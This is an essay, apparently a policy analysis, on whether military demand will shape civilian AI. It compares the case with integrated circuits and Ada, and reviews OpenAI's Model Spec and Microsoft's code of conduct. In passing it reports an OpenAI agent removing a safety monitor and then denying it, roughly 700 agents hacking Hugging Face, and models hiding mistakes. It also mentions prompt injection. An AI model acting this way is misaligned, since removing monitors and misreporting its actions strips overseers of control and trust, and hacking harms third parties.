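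Many of the military's problems with AI are also civilian ones. Prompt injection, for example, threatens a bank that uses AI to read email as much as a headquarters that uses it to read captured documents, and a method that protected one would probably protect the other. The same is true of methods for catching a model that hides its mistakes or switching off an agent that has strayed from its task. Civilians could use these methods without sharing the Pentagon's views about refusals.

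One obstacle is uncertain funding, since the Pentagon has proposed cuts to its own testing office. The other is that the military has good reasons to keep some results secret, because a published list of ways to fool its models would help its enemies. Methods are easier to publish than failures, so civilians might get the test without learning which models failed it.

Published testing methods are still the most promising way for military demand to make ordinary AI safer. They are also the only way that works even if the military has a separate variant of a model, because they can be used on any model.

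### Why chips spread and Ada didn't

Military demand affected two older technologies in different ways. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959, putting several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. The first chips cost too much for most civilian products, but the Air Force could afford them for its Minuteman II missile and NASA could afford them for the Apollo guidance computer, both of which needed small, light, reliable electronics.

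According to John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), defence and space buyers took the entire American output of integrated circuits in 1962, worth about $4 million, at an average price of $50. By 1968 the market was worth about $312 million and their share had fallen to 37 percent. Manufacturers had learned to make chips in quantity, so the average price had dropped to $2.33 and civilian companies could afford them.

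The Pentagon bought those chips but mostly didn't design them. Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild's semiconductor business, accepted little military research money, partly because he wanted his own engineers to decide what to develop.

The Pentagon itself wrote the specification for the programming language Ada. In the 1970s, the Pentagon's software used more than 450 programming languages and dialects, which made programs expensive to maintain and hard to reuse. Officials drew up detailed requirements for a single replacement, held a competition and chose a design by Jean Ichbiah's team in France. From 1983 the Pentagon required Ada for much of its new software, and Congress later wrote a version of that rule into law.

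Ada helped programmers catch mistakes early, but its first compilers, which turn code into programs a computer can run, were slow and expensive. Most companies preferred C, which was cheap and which their programmers already knew. Even defence contractors often asked for exemptions. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) recommended limiting the requirement to warfighting software, and the Pentagon dropped the requirement altogether that year. Ada is still used in aircraft, air traffic control and railway signalling, where software errors can kill people.

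| | Integrated circuits | Ada | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military share of the market | All of it at first | Small and shrinking | Very small |
| What the military asked for | Smaller, lighter, more reliable parts | Its own standard | Reliability, but also control over limits and refusals |
| Cost to civilians of adopting it | Fell every year | New tools and retraining | Low for reliability, possibly high for fewer refusals |
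| Civilian demand for the same thing | Strong | Mostly where errors kill | Strong for reliability, mixed for refusals |

The difference was partly timing. The military was the chip industry's first customer, so its money paid for the manufacturing experience that made chips cheap for everyone. It came to software late and tried to change what a large industry was already doing. It has come to AI even later, after companies had built their models for civilians and sold them widely.

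The other difference was whether civilians wanted the same thing as the military. Makers of computers and hearing aids wanted smaller, more reliable components, regardless of who had paid for the first ones. Most programmers didn't want Ada, and those who did had much the same worries as the Pentagon. If AI follows this pattern, the military's demand for models that resist forged instructions should spread fairly easily, though companies might well have developed such models anyway. A demand for fewer refusals about explosives should, like the demand for Ada, stay with the customer who asked for it.

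### Two new rulebooks

In the autumn of 2026, two large developers published rules that a military officer might find familiar. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and put "faithfulness to human intent" at its foundation. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Someone looking for military influence on the AI that everyone uses could easily cite both documents.

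OpenAI's Model Spec most closely resembles mission command. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the new version's longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in exactly the cases that people didn't anticipate. The Spec also has a "chain of command" for settling conflicts between instructions.

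OpenAI gives a different reason for the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It says its models now take more consequential actions and will meet situations that their instructions don't cover, so they need to understand what people intend. OpenAI had recent evidence of the problem. A week earlier, it had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

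The dates support OpenAI's account. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* describes the same chain of command in the February 2025 edition, five months before the Pentagon contracts, and the phrase goes back to the first edition in 2024. Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged" in the new edition.

OpenAI's order of authority is also the reverse of what the Pentagon wants. The company's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer building on the model, then those of the user. A commander using ChatGPT would rank below a software company, which is the arrangement Hegseth found intolerable in Anthropic's case. The model also has less discretion than a good lieutenant. If it expects a person to regret a request, such as sending an angry email, it should raise the concern and leave the decision to them. The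 Army expects a lieutenant who can't reach the captain to depart from an order that no longer fits the situation.

Microsoft's code is even less military in character. It forbids models to carry out offensive cyber operations, which even Anthropic had allowed the Pentagon to do with Claude (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). Microsoft says its overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control of AI, and cites recent hacking campaigns by AI agents. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, pointed to the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026).

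The hack can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft had been working on the code for five to six months when it published the draft in mid-September. Work must have begun in March or April, within weeks of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The timing suggests a connection, but Microsoft held these views before the break. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, from November 2025, Suleyman rejected highly autonomous AI in favour of systems that work within limits, and an older Microsoft policy paper traces the commitment to human control to principles the company adopted in 2018. Microsoft hasn't yet trained any model on the code. It plans to revise the draft after public comment and use it from 2027.

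Developers and generals can want controllable machines for separate reasons. Developers fear that their agents will do something nobody asked for, while generals fear this of their weapons and also fear that a supplier will interfere. Both will write rules about oversight and shutdown, so similar wording is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

Better evidence would be a draft of either document with comments from defence officials, an account from someone who trained the models, or a public rule that changed soon after a contract called for the same change in similar words. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* makes such changes easier to check, because it describes the February 2025 edition as covering every reason for which the company's models should refuse. It would be fair to suspect military influence if a later edition dropped a reason for refusal that mainly inconvenienced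 soldiers and OpenAI gave no civilian explanation.

Researchers could also test for military influence by putting realistic military questions to each new public version of a model. Suppose a company's public model began refusing fewer of these questions after the company signed with the Pentagon, but still refused medical and legal questions as often as before. If models from companies without defence contracts showed no such change, military demand would be the most likely cause. If refusals fell on every subject, pressure from ordinary customers would explain it better. EdgeRunner's veterans have already written suitable questions, but the questions are private, so either EdgeRunner would have to run the test or someone else would have to write new ones.
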